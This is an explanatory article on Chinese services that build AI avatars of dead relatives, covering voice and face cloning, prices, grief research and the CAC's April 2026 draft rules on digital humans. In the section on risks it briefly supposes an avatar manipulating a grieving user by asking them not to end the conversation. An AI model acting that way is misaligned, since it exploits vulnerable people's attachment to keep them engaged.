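# AI avatars of deceased relatives and China's 2026 rules on digital humans

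## How a dead person is rebuilt as an avatar, and who sells it in China

An avatar of the dead is a moving, talking computer likeness of a particular person who has died, often a parent or a child. The buyer is usually a relative. Chinese media call making such an avatar "AI resurrection". It is a type of digital human, a virtual figure that simulates human appearance and has a voice, behaviour, personality or the ability to interact. Most digital humans in China are not modelled on a real person, and they present goods in online shops or answer customers' questions.

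Cheng (2025), in an article on the private law of AI resurrection, describes China as the place where the technology for making avatars of the dead and the trade in them are most advanced, though companies in the United States and South Korea sell them too. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, published draft rules that would require a person's consent before anyone makes a digital human in his or her likeness. The dead cannot consent, and who may consent for them, and to what, depends partly on what a company copies. The avatars range from a photograph with moving lips to a program that holds a conversation in a dead father's voice.

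### What the family hands over

A recognisable likeness takes very little material. In Zhoushan Evening News' *“AI复活”的终点是疗愈* (2024), a maker describes asking customers for fifteen seconds of sound and either ten seconds of video showing the face from the front or at least one frontal photograph. The work took about a week. In July 2024, MPR News (2024) reported that Silicon Intelligence, a large digital-human company in Nanjing, wanted less than a minute of good video and audio for its most basic avatar. By December 2025, a single photograph and a six-second audio clip could be enough, according to *Forever, in code*, Wu Kunling's (2025) account of how the Nanjing company Super Brain works.

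Those scraps record a face and a voice, but almost nothing about what the person believed or how they told a story. Super Brain therefore asks for detailed recollections, ideally diaries or memoirs, and its staff ask many questions about the person's views on various topics. When the person is already dead, the relatives presumably have to answer, so the avatar partly reflects how they saw the person.

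Chat logs are probably the best ordinary source for a dead person's wording, because that person typed them, but they are awkward to extract. 黄欣玥 (Huang Xinyue, 2026), in *AI“复活”父亲后，一对东亚父子的赛博和解*, follows a graduate student in AI who built an avatar of his father at home. His slowest step was getting the messages out of WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, which lets users move their history between devices but offers no easy way to save it on a computer. That took nearly two hours, and loading the more than 3,000 messages between him and his father into his system took under an hour more. WeChat voice messages can also be used to clone the voice. An online seller in Xinmin Weekly (2024) asked for sixty seconds of audio in total, from any mix of recordings, WeChat voice messages and old videos.

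### Voice, face and persona

*The Appeal Mechanism, Ethical Dilemma and Value Guidance of AI Resurrection* (Huang Jinquan, 2026) divides the making of an avatar into image reconstruction, speech synthesis, animation and human-computer interaction. Silicon Intelligence (硅基智能) describes its own process as cloning voice, appearance and thought. Neither Silicon Intelligence nor Super Brain discloses its tools, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Conversing With the Departed* (2024), but the standard methods are public and work roughly as follows.

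Voice cloning starts with a speech-synthesis model trained on recordings of many speakers. A second program converts a recording of the dead person into a list of numbers representing the voice's timbre, pitch and accent. The synthesis model uses these numbers to speak new text in something close to the dead person's voice. Six seconds of recording can be enough because the model already contains what speakers have in common, such as pronunciation and sentence rhythm, and needs the clip only for what distinguishes the voice. The model fills in whatever the clip lacks with something typical. For example, six seconds of calm speech don't capture how a man laughed or scolded. With longer recordings, engineers can train the model further on that one voice and capture more of this variation. Wu Kunling reports that Super Brain also employs specialists to add emotion to the speech.

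Animating a photograph works similarly. A model trained on videos of people talking takes the photograph and the finished soundtrack, calculates where the lips, jaw, eyelids and head should be in each frame, and redraws the face to match. If the photograph shows the person from the front with a closed mouth, the model has to invent their teeth and profile. Video of the person when they were alive gives it real ones to copy. Huang Jinquan also lists methods that film studios use, in which technicians build a three-dimensional model of the person and animate it frame by frame or by recording an actor's movements.

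The avatar's words come from a large language model, a program that generates text after training on enormous quantities of writing. The model doesn't imitate a particular person by default, so developers commonly write a description of the deceased (name, family ties, dialect, pet phrases, main life events) and include it in every exchange. They store chat logs and recollections in a searchable file, and for each question the software finds the relevant passages and adds them to the model's input with the description. Another method is to train the model further on the person's own messages, which makes its wording more like theirs. Zhang Zewei, Super Brain's founder, told City News Service that the work amounts to "training a personalized model on top of a large AI system" and that more data makes the result more lifelike (*In China, AI brings the dead 'back,' raises questions for the living*,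 2026). The layout of replies matters too. The graduate student's model at first answered in one long block, unlike a chat between relatives, and he had to adjust it until it broke its replies into separate lines.

In a finished interactive avatar, these parts run in sequence each time the relative speaks. Speech recognition turns the relative's words into text, the language model writes a reply, the voice model speaks it, and the face model moves the lips to match. The avatar's memories are passages of text. According to Huang Jinquan, the digital human has no real memory, and its conversation relies heavily on data entered beforehand. If that data doesn't include the name of the family's first dog, the model may well make up a plausible one.

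Relatives may tolerate factual errors in an avatar. 科技小蘑菇 (2026), in *和已故的人“再说一次话”*, summarises an experiment at the University of Colorado Boulder with 16 bereaved people aged 22 to 50. Each described a dead relative or friend to a researcher over video while a colleague typed the details into a language model. Each then spent about twenty minutes with a version of the model that spoke as the dead person and about twenty with one that spoke about him or her in the third person. Nearly all preferred the first version. They overlooked invented or mistaken facts if the manner was right, but a single word out of character or a sudden formal tone put them off at once.

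That finding bears on Super Brain's own evidence of quality. The company tests each avatar with the client before delivery, and Zhang Zewei says more than 90 percent of clients find the copy of the person's mind convincing. If clients judge by tone, their approval is good evidence that the avatar sounds right but weak evidence that it shares the dead person's opinions. Accuracy is also not always the aim. City News Service describes a couple whose daughter died at nine. They feed her avatar imagined schooling, hobbies and milestones, and the system uses these to generate a life she never had.

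### From a fixed video to an avatar that answers

Companies combine these parts in different ways, and the main difference for the family is who chooses the words. In a fixed video, a person writes a script and the company renders it once. Fortune (2026) reported that Vaice, a South Korean company, works from a few photographs and short voice samples and charges 600,000 won (about $390) for three to five minutes. A fixed video can reproduce looks and voice well, and the family can check every sentence before anyone else sees it, but the video cannot respond to viewers.

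A text chatbot can imitate how a dead person wrote, without a face or voice. Two such services, Project December and Séance AI, generate conversation from diaries, text messages and emails. These chatbots can answer any question, but like all language models, they can get facts wrong.

In a live video call, a human operator sits in front of a camera while software replaces the operator's face and voice with the dead person's. In 2024, Xinmin Weekly put the cost at around 1,000 yuan and said the technique was not new. Sixth Tone's *Grieving in the Age of AI* describes a client named Yang who paid Zhang Zewei around 10,000 yuan (about $1,387) to appear as Yang's dead uncle on a video call to Yang's grandmother. Yang told Zhang to greet her and keep the call short, since a longer talk might make her suspicious. An operator can respond sensibly to an unexpected remark, while software may not.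 But the operator knows only what the family has passed on and cannot be available every evening.

The autonomous interactive avatar uses a language model instead of a human operator. It is available at any hour, and relatives can keep adding material after delivery. It reproduces the dead person's appearance, voice and, with enough text, turns of phrase. Nobody reviews its replies before the mourner hears them, so neither the family nor the company can predict what it will say to a grieving child.

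Two American companies played back recordings of the person instead of generating new speech. HereAfter, which announced its closure in July 2026, recorded people answering a program's questions while they were alive. When relatives later asked a question, the software played the recording that fitted best, as DoNews' *用AI“复活”家人，似乎不是个好生意* (2026) explains. StoryFile did something similar with video. Every word is the person's own, and the person helped make the archive. But the archive contains no answers to questions that nobody thought to ask in time, and this method doesn't work for a family whose relative died without recording anything.

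### The Chinese trade

Before companies sold avatars of the dead as packages, families had to organise the work themselves. Walsh (2023), in a report for the news agency AFP, described a father named Wu who gathered photographs, videos and recordings of his dead son and spent thousands of dollars on AI firms that cloned the son's face and voice, with rudimentary results. Zhang Zewei, who had worked with Wu, began offering avatars of the dead through his own company in March 2023.

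Reporters covering this trade cite Super Brain most often. Zhang Zewei, who previously made AI courses, traces the business to a friend whose father died suddenly. The family used AI to simulate video calls from the father to his elderly mother. Later requests included avatars of dead siblings to reassure ageing parents, wedding messages from the dead, and avatars of children who died young. An avatar takes about a month to build, and the more expensive packages sometimes include a tablet for the calls. Most families use the avatar only occasionally, on holidays, birthdays and anniversaries.

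Super Brain's clients sign an authorisation for the use of portraits and voices, and they supply a death certificate and proof of kinship. Staff check their background and state of mind. The company once refused a mother in Shanghai who wanted an avatar of her dead daughter, because the mother was fragile and had attempted suicide. Zhang Zewei told AFP that the company always obtains consent from the family of the deceased, according to *China seeks to rein in risks from AI 'digital humans'*, an AFP report published in The Star.

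Super Brain's customer numbers are uncertain because they all seem to come from the company. Xinmin Weekly reported more than 1,000 completed orders in April 2024. In December 2025, Wu Kunling put the number of orders at over 20,000 and the company's share of the domestic market at roughly 30 percent as of that June. City News Service reported more than 1,000 families since 2023 in April 2026, a figure that may be out of date. The 20,000 orders may include avatars of living people, which Super Brain also makes, some of them for influencers who sell advice. A few thousand bereaved customers is a safer guess than 20,000, and it fits DeepLearning.AI's 2024 estimate of several thousand for Super Brain and Silicon Intelligence together.

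Many small sellers also offer avatars on shopping platforms. xinmin.cn (2024) interviewed one under the pseudonym Zhang Wei, who received several dozen enquiries in one day shortly before Qingming, the tomb-sweeping festival in April. Work that used to cost thousands of yuan, sometimes more than ten thousand, could now be done for under a hundred. Zhang Wei was still gloomy about the business. The software is so easy to use that anyone can compete, and the cheap avatars have stiff faces and toneless voices. Small sellers don't require Super Brain's paperwork for a ten-yuan order, and they can't know whether a customer has the right to use a photograph or what the customer will do with the avatar.

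| When | Seller and product | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Super Brain, basic chat avatar in a phone app | $1,400–2,800 | *Conversing With the Departed* |
| 2024 | Super Brain, the same | $700–1,400 | *Conversing With the Departed* |
| April 2024 | Online seller, talking photograph of up to 30 seconds | 199 yuan | Xinmin Weekly |
| April 2024 | Online seller, voice clone | 499 yuan | Xinmin Weekly |
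| July 2024 | Silicon Intelligence, most basic avatar | 199 yuan | MPR News |
| December 2025 | Super Brain, basic interactive avatar | about 2,000 yuan, then about 300 a year | Wu Kunling |
| April 2026 | Super Brain, depending on data and customisation | 1,000–10,000 yuan | City News Service |
| April 2026 | Platform sellers, animated photograph | about 20 yuan | City News Service |
| April 2026 | Platform sellers, added voice clone | about 100 yuan | City News Service |

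The price of Super Brain's cheapest avatar fell from about 10,000 yuan to between 1,000 and 2,000 yuan (at roughly seven yuan to the dollar) in a little over two years, while the price of its most expensive has hardly changed since 2024. This is probably because software can now copy a face, but someone still has to collect and sort a lifetime of memories. Zhang Zewei identified that as the bottleneck in 2024, when he told MPR News that the crucial part was "cloning a person's thoughts".

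Cemeteries have begun to sell access as well. At privately run cemeteries that work with Super Brain, visitors scan a QR code on the tombstone and talk to a digital replica of the person buried there. Huang Jinquan writes that an AI likeness of the surgeon Wu Mengchao interacted with mourners at a memorial ceremony for him. 王 (Wang, 2026), in *在数字中永生，赛博空间重塑告别*, discusses such likenesses alongside the online candles that families now light instead of travelling to a grave. Sellers like to present avatars as a continuation of custom. Many Chinese homes display a portrait of a dead relative for some years, and Zhang Zewei, in The Week's *Why deepfakes of dead loved ones are big business in China*, calls an avatar "not much different from a traditional portrait, except that it's interactive", though that is a large difference.

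The market figure that news reports most often cite for this trade covers digital humans of every kind, most of them for marketing, customer service and other business uses. Xinhua, the state news agency, valued this much larger Chinese industry at around 4.1 billion yuan (some $600 million) in 2024, up 85 percent in a year. *Market for AI 'digital humans' to skyrocket* (Cang, 2025) traces the number to the research firm IDC. Estimates also vary widely with the definition used. iiMedia Research's *2025年中国数字人产业发展报告* (2025) puts the total at 33.9 billion yuan for the same year.

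*Application Proof*, Silicon Intelligence's May 2026 draft prospectus for its planned Hong Kong listing, puts the Chinese market at only 2.0 billion yuan in 2024. The figure, in the version on the exchange's document site HKEXnews, comes from a market study that the company commissioned from the consultancy CIC. CIC counts avatars of real people, both experts and family members, as one category and estimates their 2025 revenue at 0.0 billion yuan out of 2.4 billion, which means less than 50 million before rounding. Super Brain's numbers are compatible with that, since a thousand families at the top price of 10,000 yuan would have paid 10 million yuan over three years. The trade in avatars of the dead is tiny compared with the industry that the CAC set out to regulate, and rules that officials write with shop presenters in mind may fit it badly.

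### How Chinese legal documents rank

The documents that govern these avatars differ in legal force. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, or its standing committee passes laws such as the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law, which bind everyone and which courts use to decide cases. A regulator's measures rank below these laws and the regulations of the State Council, the central government, and may not contradict a law. Companies and users must still obey them, and the regulator can penalise those who do not. The rules on human-like companion services, which five agencies issued in April 2026 and which took effect on 15 July, are measures. A draft for comment binds nobody, and the agency may revise, issue or drop it after collecting objections. The CAC published its digital-human rules as a draft on 3 April 2026, with comments open until 6 May. The Supreme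 People's Court, the highest court, directs how lower courts apply laws. Its formal judicial interpretations bind those courts, and judges can cite them as grounds for a decision. Its opinions, such as those it issued on AI disputes on 7 September 2026, are ordinarily guidance. Lower courts tend to follow them, but a judge must still base the judgment on a law or a formal interpretation.

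## Zhang Xinyu and her father's avatar

Zhang Xinyu, a 47-year-old woman in the north-eastern province of Liaoning, was already a customer of Super Brain when the CAC published its draft. She had gone to the company depressed and lonely after her father died of cancer, and she now talks online with an avatar that looks and sounds like him. In an AFP report of 19 April 2026, carried by The Star, she said talking to it made her feel "fully recharged in an instant and filled with motivation once again". Some of her friends worried that she might become too immersed in a virtual world and "never be able to move on", and they called what she got from the avatar "false comfort". She replied that "even if the comfort itself is simulated, the love behind it is real".

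Wu Kunling had interviewed Zhang at greater length for the December 2025 article. Her father died in late 2021. Meditation and charity work did not take away the pain, and she compared several companies before choosing Super Brain. She gave it photographs, audio clips and written memories, and described his way of speaking and his facial expressions when he talked. The company made two versions before she was happy. She then began calling the avatar every evening to talk about her day, and finally said the "I love you" she had not had the chance to say before. She described the result as "a home with dad, mom and myself". Her mother was among those who feared she would become addicted. Neither interviewer reports whether her father had agreed to be copied, which the April draft makes important.

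The two accounts differ on when she started. According to AFP, she first approached Super Brain two years before its report, in about April 2024. Wu Kunling writes that she decided to try the service in May, apparently May 2025. She had therefore been using the avatar for between eleven months and two years when AFP's report appeared, and either way, she began more than two years after her father's death. Her nightly calls are unusual among Super Brain's clients, most of whom use the avatar only occasionally.

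Her account is good evidence that an avatar can keep comforting someone after the novelty has worn off, but much weaker evidence that it improved her life. Nobody measured her grief before she started, and grief tends to ease anyway, so she might have regained her confidence by 2026 without an avatar. Feeling recharged after a call also doesn't mean she still feels better the next morning. Both articles quote Super Brain's founder, Zhang Zewei, and the company may have put the reporters in touch with her. It would have had little reason to introduce a client who gave up after a week. Zhang Zewei told City News Service that he had seen children recover from depression after talking to recreated parents. That claim has the same weaknesses, and he has a commercial interest in making it.

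Her friends made two objections, and her reply addresses only one. The first, "false comfort", is that her relief comes from a program that never knew her. She can fairly answer that the relief is real even though her father's half of the conversation is not. Scientific American's *Can Digital Ghosts Help Us Heal?* (2025) describes a similar defence from the cartoonist Amy Kurzweil and the philosopher Daniel Story. Films frighten people who know that nothing on the screen is happening, and an avatar can move a mourner in the same way, provided she treats it as a kind of fiction. Nothing suggests that Zhang Xinyu is confused about what she is talking to. The second objection, that she will "never be able to move on", is a prediction, and the sincerity of her love does not make it less likely to come true and, if anything, makes it more likely.

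### Prolonged grief and continuing bonds

People who do not move on, in roughly the friends' sense, may have what psychiatrists call prolonged grief disorder. *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an intense and persistent yearning for the dead person, together with other symptoms that hinder daily life. The World Health Organization's diagnostic manual requires this to last at least six months after the death, and the American Psychiatric Association's manual requires a year for adults. The American manual's other symptoms include disbelief about the death, avoidance of reminders that the person is gone, and a sense that life has no meaning. Lu and colleagues put the rate at about 9.8 percent after natural deaths and as high as 49 percent after unnatural ones, such as accidents, suicides and killings.

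Zhang Xinyu's father died of an illness, which puts her in the lower-risk group, though a terminal illness carries its own risk. *Prolonged grief disorder in end-of-life care* cites a study in which 28 of 32 people caring for terminally ill patients were at risk of the disorder before the patient died. Manevich and Haber (2026), in *Non-death loss and GenAI*, cite a meta-analysis in which grief before the death was the strongest predictor of prolonged grief, ahead of depression, a sudden or violent death, an anxious attachment style, and the loss of a child or partner. Neither interviewer reports whether Zhang Xinyu nursed her father or whether a doctor ever diagnosed her with the disorder, and sadness and loneliness two years after a death are not enough for a diagnosis.

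The diagnosis does not require anyone to let go of the dead. Much of the older grief therapy did aim for mourners to detach gradually from the dead person and reach closure. In 1996 Dennis Klass, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman set out a different view in *Continuing Bonds*, and it has since become influential. *The digital afterlife*, by Moriuchi, Hollebeek and colleagues, summarises it as the view that mourners often keep up a relationship with the dead, and that doing so may help them adjust. They keep the person's belongings, visit places the person used to go, or imagine what the person would have said. Families also keep up the relationship through grave sweeping, when they make offerings and talk at the tomb.

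This research contradicts the friends if they meant that a healthy daughter would have let go of her father by now, but it doesn't show that every way of keeping him is healthy. According to Manevich and Haber, mourning traditionally turned an outward relationship into an inward one, made of memories and the mourner's own sense of the person. A daughter who has managed this can imagine what her father would say about a quarrel at work, while Zhang Xinyu can ask the avatar. Asking it may keep her sense of him fresh, or it may prevent her from forming one that works without a phone, and the dispute over avatars and grief is largely about which of these happens.

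Mary-Frances O'Connor, a psychologist at the University of Arizona who studies loss with brain scans, gave Scientific American a reason to fear the second possibility. She says the brain encodes a loved person as permanent, and that grieving is the slow process of learning otherwise. In an unpublished study, she and her colleagues asked widows and widowers to track their daily ups and downs. At first, participants felt more grief when they thought of their spouse than on other days. After two years, most reported less grief than average when they thought of their spouse. Perhaps part of that learning comes from the person's absence, in which case an avatar that answers every evening would prevent some of it. Nobody seems to have asked Zhang Xinyu whether remembering her father without the avatar hurts less than it did before, which O'Connor's study suggests would be a way to test the friends'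 prediction.

Some scholars distrust the idea that grief has a normal course. *Never say goodbye* (2026) argues that AI grief products treat grief as a technical problem, and that documentaries about them reinforce the line between normal and abnormal mourning. This criticism has some merit. Feeling in contact with the dead is common without any AI, even if most people would find it odd to call a dead father every night. *The impact of after-death communications on grief and meaning-making among the bereaved* reviews 14 interview-based studies of such experiences, with 1,971 bereaved participants, and finds both comfort and conflict in them. The oddness of Zhang Xinyu's calls should not count against her. It matters much more whether she can still run her life and bear the fact that her father is dead.

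### What studies of users have found

In the study closest to her case, *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had talked to a chatbot of someone who had died. All had done so for at least a month, and two had for two years. Li and Lan recruited them on social media platforms where people discuss digital mourning. Most were in their twenties, and half had lost a grandparent. Seventeen used Doubao, ByteDance's general-purpose chatbot, so few had anything as elaborate as Zhang Xinyu's video calls.

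Most users reported relief. One reason was that the people around them had run out of patience. When one woman told a friend how she felt about her grandfather's death, the friend answered that what was done was done. A chatbot is available at any hour, and users did not fear exhausting it. Another woman called hers a crutch that could support her for a moment. A third had felt guilty ever since thinking, while her grandmother was suffering, that her grandmother might be better off dead. Talking to the AI grandmother felt like forgiveness, and it helped even though she knew it was not real. Zhang Xinyu found the same kind of comfort in telling her father's avatar a belated "I love you." A photograph could not have given her that comfort, because it depended on a reply.

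Li and Lan also found that the conversations changed what people remembered. Users choose what to tell the chatbot, the chatbot repeats it, and those memories grow stronger than the rest. A woman with an AI version of her father said she was gradually forgetting his stern and stubborn side, because she did not want him to become like that. Another user showed her AI grandmother an old photograph, and it replied with a story about a windy day and a scarf. She could not tell whether she had forgotten the episode or the program had invented it.

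Something similar could happen to Zhang Xinyu. She supplied the memories and descriptions that Super Brain worked from, and she values the avatar partly because it can create new moments with her father. After many months of nightly calls, she may remember him saying things he never said. Her friends did not mention this risk, which could affect someone who is otherwise grieving well.

The same interviews are more reassuring about dependence. Many of the 26 were wary of it, and some limited their use. The chatbot's errors helped, since an illogical answer or a wrong memory reminded them what they were talking to. One man, however, attributed his AI uncle's lapses to the uncle's age. The sample also leans towards satisfied users. Li and Lan accept that recruiting online may have brought in people who like new technology, and their one-month minimum excluded anyone who disliked a chatbot and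 stopped using it before then.

*Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Colorado Boulder experiment that avoided that problem, because its 16 bereaved participants did not have to be users already. However, each person had only one session of text chat. An operator checked every reply before sending it, so replies took 60 to 90 seconds. Ten of the 16 chose a grandparent, and only two had lost the person within the past year.

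The reactions were still strong. In CU Boulder's *If you could chat with an AI ghost*, a 32-year-old woman said of her grandmother, who had died five years earlier, "I can see her. I can feel her." Participants also worried that they might become dependent. In Smithsonian magazine's *Would You Chat With an A.I. ‘Ghost’ of a Deceased Loved One?* (2026), one imagined growing fonder of the program over several months and said, "I don't know if I would like the person I would become." Forty minutes of text can therefore produce the kind of lift that Zhang Xinyu describes, but the experiment did not test the effects of a year of evening conversations.

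An older study, *The "Conversation" about Loss* (2023), covered longer use. Anna Xygkou of the University of Kent and six colleagues interviewed ten mourners who had turned to chatbots. The users seemed to find socialising easier, because they no longer worried about burdening anyone with their grief. The researchers had expected them to withdraw from other people. Xygkou told Undark (2024) that the majority had talked to the chatbots for less than a year, mostly as a transitional stage while their grief was most intense. If that is typical, most people stop on their own, and the friends' "never" is too strong. By April 2026 Zhang Xinyu had been using her father's avatar for at least eleven months and had not stopped, but she had also started much longer after the death than people in that early stage of grief.

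A study by Kawashima, Kempe and Koga (2023) gives the friends more support. It measured how much bereaved people wanted to keep a digital bond with the dead, then measured their symptoms of prolonged grief about five months later. Manevich and Haber report that a stronger wish predicted worse symptoms. But wanting a digital bond is different from using an avatar. People in the deepest grief probably want the dead back most, and they will probably still be grieving hardest five months later, with or without a chatbot. The result is therefore better evidence about who is likely to approach a company such as Super Brain than about how its avatars affect them. It still suggests that the customers are more fragile than the average mourner.

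Several other recent studies asked people what they thought of avatars, or whether they would use one. Lu and colleagues interviewed 25 graduates in Guangdong province in October 2024, 23 of whom had lost someone. They thought an avatar could be comforting but feared dependence, and one said it might keep a mourner "trapped in the past". Lei, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked 18 people from 11 parts of China how they would feel about an avatar of themselves, and some feared, as Wu Kunling reports, that it would delay their relatives' recovery.

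Moriuchi and colleagues showed videos about the technology to two groups, of 197 and 200 people, and found that willingness to use it was concentrated in the first seven or eight years after a loss. *Ethical dilemmas and the reconstruction of subjectivity in digital mourning* is an imperfect match for Zhang Xinyu, even though it surveyed cancer patients' relatives, because 62 percent of its 129 respondents were aged 18 to 25 and only four were between 41 and 50. These studies show that many people share her friends' worry, but not whether it is justified.

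### Trials and long follow-ups

There appears to be no controlled trial of an avatar of the dead, nor any study that measured users' grief repeatedly over a year or more. Trials of other help for the bereaved are plentiful. For *Care of Bereaved Persons* (2026), Ahluwalia, Bandini and Maglione searched eight databases for randomised trials. HealthDay's *Psychotherapy can improve grief disorder for bereaved persons* (2026) reports that the review covered 169 trials and concluded that individual psychotherapy can improve grief disorder and depression, though the trials carried a substantial risk of bias. The treatment categories included support groups, drugs, self-help, and writing, music and art therapy, but not avatars of the dead.

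*Digital grief technology to support bereavement* (Soh, Goh and colleagues, 2026) reviews 30 articles and lists reduced grief and depression among the technology's benefits. But it counts online therapy and support groups as grief technology, along with chatbots and recreated voices, so a company that sells avatars could not honestly cite that result as evidence for its product.

A more conventional app shows that the research is feasible. My Grief is an app for bereaved adults, and a randomised trial in Sweden found that it eased symptoms of prolonged grief and post-traumatic stress in bereaved parents in the short term. *A 1-year follow-up of the My Grief app for prolonged grief* then measured users' symptoms at three, six and twelve months. The parents had lost a child one to ten years before and scored at least 17 on a standard questionnaire for prolonged grief. The researchers excluded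 anyone who reported suicidal thoughts or psychosis. For ethical reasons, they gave the control group the app after three months, so even this study cannot compare users with non-users over a full year.

A trial of avatars could use most of this design, but it would also need to follow participants after the researchers switch the avatar off, because Zhang Xinyu's friends worry about how she would cope without it. Until someone runs such a trial, claims that avatars heal grief or block it are guesses.

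### Who is likely to benefit and who is at risk

The argument that avatars comfort people applies to mourners who are some way past the death and have something particular left to say. Robert Neimeyer, a therapist at the University of Memphis and one of Xygkou's co-authors, sometimes asks patients to imagine a dead relative sitting next to them, healed of the pain they carried in life, and picture the conversation. He told Scientific American that an AI version might have a similar effect. The magazine's writer tried it with a chatbot of a father who had been dead for 12 years, asked why he had always been so selfish, and came away with more sympathy for him.

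Li and Lan think using a chatbot is most likely to be healthy when people remember what it is, keep some emotional distance and treat it as a supplement to other support. For someone who does this and whose friends are tired of hearing about the loss, a few months of conversations will probably do more good than harm.

O'Connor worries most about people in the first shock of loss. They may already half believe that the dead person is still present, and in one study about a third of them felt that the person had contacted them. However, Xygkou's ten interviewees mostly used chatbots at this early stage and felt better for it. Mourners badly hurt by a chatbot would be less likely to volunteer for an interview, so these interviews do not refute O'Connor, but they do suggest that early use is not always harmful.

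Neimeyer points to a different group, the 7 to 10 percent of bereaved people who are constantly fearful and insecure in their relationships. He considers them the most vulnerable to "a kind of addictive engagement". Manevich and Haber explain that some researchers think prolonged grief involves brain mechanisms like those of addiction. If they are right, each call might relieve the yearning that evening but strengthen it the next day, although nobody has yet shown that avatars do this. Nora Lindemann, a technology ethicist at Osnabrück University, also worries that avatars let users live in a "pretend, in-between stage" instead of adjusting to a world without the person, Smithsonian magazine reports.

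Companies can raise or lower these risks. O'Connor warns against using social networks' tricks for holding attention, such as having an avatar ask the user not to end the conversation. Super Brain sensibly refused to recreate a Shanghai woman's daughter because the mother had attempted suicide, and the My Grief researchers took a similar precaution. A seller who charges ten yuan on a shopping platform is unlikely to ask about a customer's mental health. Since July 2026, the companion rules have also required providers to warn users who become dependent.

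Zhang Xinyu does not fit fully into either case. She started more than two years after the death, she knows what the avatar is, and the home she describes includes her living mother. These facts suggest that the avatar is a comfort. But she called it every night, and nothing suggests that she plans to stop. Her mother's unease also deserves some weight, since she presumably sees how Zhang is between calls. This evidence justifies her friends' worry but is not enough to justify saying "never".

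The risk may also change as the technology improves. Li and Lan's interviewees stayed aware that they were talking to a program partly because it made mistakes, and a better avatar will make fewer. Zhang Xinyu told Wu Kunling that she would try newer technology if it brought her closer to her father.

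## The April 2026 draft rules and consent for the dead

Zhang Xinyu's father died in late 2021, more than a year before Super Brain began selling avatars of the dead, so he almost certainly did not agree to become one. The April draft would require such consent but appears to contain no rule for people who have already died. Whether a company could lawfully build an avatar like her father's under the draft would depend on how officials and judges treat such cases.

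### What the draft covers

The draft has 27 articles in five chapters, according to China National Radio's *网信办拟出台新规 全流程规范数字虚拟人服务* (2026). It would apply to organisations and individuals who use digital humans to provide internet information services to the public in China. The second chapter covers the rights of people whose likeness or data are used in a digital human, and the third sets standards for the services.

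Under the draft, a digital human must have a simulated human appearance, and either software or a live person may control it. An interactive avatar like Zhang Xinyu's clearly fits, and so does a video call in which an operator appears with a dead uncle's face. A fixed video with moving lips and a cloned voice probably fits too. A text chatbot that imitates a dead man from his diaries and a voice clone without a picture seem to fall outside the draft, because neither has a simulated appearance. A diary can reveal far more about someone than a photograph, so the appearance requirement makes more sense if the CAC was thinking of shop presenters than if it aimed to protect the dead.

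In CTILS's *Analysis of China’s Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026), the lawyer Ma Xiangxiang describes the three roles that have duties under the draft. Providers offer the service, so Super Brain would be one. Technical supporters supply the underlying technology, such as a language model. Users are people or organisations that produce, copy or publish information with the service. A daughter who posts clips of her father's avatar would be a user and have duties over what she posts. Her position is less clear if she only talks to the avatar at home.

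*数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议* (Huang Chunlin, 2026), a lawyer's guide to the draft for retailers, adds the person the digital human is modelled on. Its examples are performers, influencers and employees, who are all alive and can negotiate a contract. In August, *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* (Chen Bing, 2026), by a law professor at Nankai University, counted the platforms that spread the content as a fourth party with duties. Chen summed up the division of blame between providers and users as a rule that whoever actually controls the digital human bears final responsibility for it.

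### Separate consent and the right to withdraw it

Under Article 7, anyone who wants to use a natural person's sensitive personal information to build a model or generate an image must first fully inform that person and obtain their separate consent. Separate consent applies to this specific use, so agreeing to a company's general terms is not enough. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, already requires separate consent for sensitive information. It also requires companies to tell people certain things, including who will process the data, for what purpose and for how long, why the processing is necessary and how it may affect them. An honest notice for an avatar would presumably explain that software will make up new sentences in the person's voice.

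Companies may dispute which materials count as sensitive. Huang Chunlin thinks that facial features, voice data, movements and even habits of speech are very probably sensitive when a company collects them to generate a digital human. But DLA Piper's *China definition and handling of sensitive personal information helpfully clarified* (2025) explains that a national standard narrowed the category when it took effect in November 2025. A father's messages about his cancer would still count because the law names health data as sensitive, but his messages about dinner might not. A company could also argue that it needs no separate consent for the face in a photograph if it animates the photograph without using it to identify anyone.

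That argument would probably fail. Chen says the draft bans anyone from modelling a specific person's likeness or voice without that person's consent, with no exception for less sensitive material. The next article, Article 8, may settle the matter. It forbids digital humans that are "highly similar" to identifiable individuals without permission, according to AI CERTs, a certification company whose summary is less authoritative than a lawyer's.

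If a person later withdraws consent, the company must delete the personal information, may not retain it in any form, and must cancel the digital human unless the parties have agreed otherwise, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures* (2026). Digital Policy Alert describes withdrawal as a right of users, while China National Radio describes it as a right of the natural person. The second fits Article 7 better, since the article protects the person whose data the company uses. The user and the natural person are the same when a presenter hires a company to copy her own face, but not when a daughter uses an avatar of her dead father.

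"In any form" is a demanding standard for an avatar. The company would have to erase the photographs, the recordings, the list of numbers that represents the father's voice, the written description of his character and the searchable file of his messages. If engineers had trained a model further on those messages, it would still be influenced by them after the originals were deleted, so the company would presumably have to discard that version of the model too. The draft also requires providers to keep logs, according to Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services*. A log of a daughter's evening calls could contain a lot of her father's data, which the company would somehow have to remove while keeping the log.

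The exception for other agreements is also puzzling. An avatar of a particular man consists largely of his data, so it is hard to see how the avatar could remain once all that data is deleted. The CAC may have had in mind commercial presenters, whose figures a company could redraw with another face. Huang Chunlin advises retailers to put in writing beforehand what will happen to old footage and model parameters when permission ends. Families ordering an avatar would be wise to ask for the same written terms.

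Article 14 would require providers and users to process data only for a specific purpose and within a specific scope, to take it from lawful sources, and to protect it in storage and transmission against leaks and misuse. A daughter's own photographs of her father pose little difficulty. A company would have to be more careful with messages taken from a locked phone or a relative's account. Family videos also contain other people's faces.

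Some of the draft's other rules would help mourners more directly. Providers could not trick or pressure users into staying when they want to leave, which would seem to cover Mary-Frances O'Connor's worry about an avatar that begs a mourner not to hang up. A Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026) says the draft also encourages providers to intervene when a user shows suicidal tendencies. The draft also has a labelling rule, a ban on virtual relatives for minors and a ban on using digital humans to bypass identity checks.

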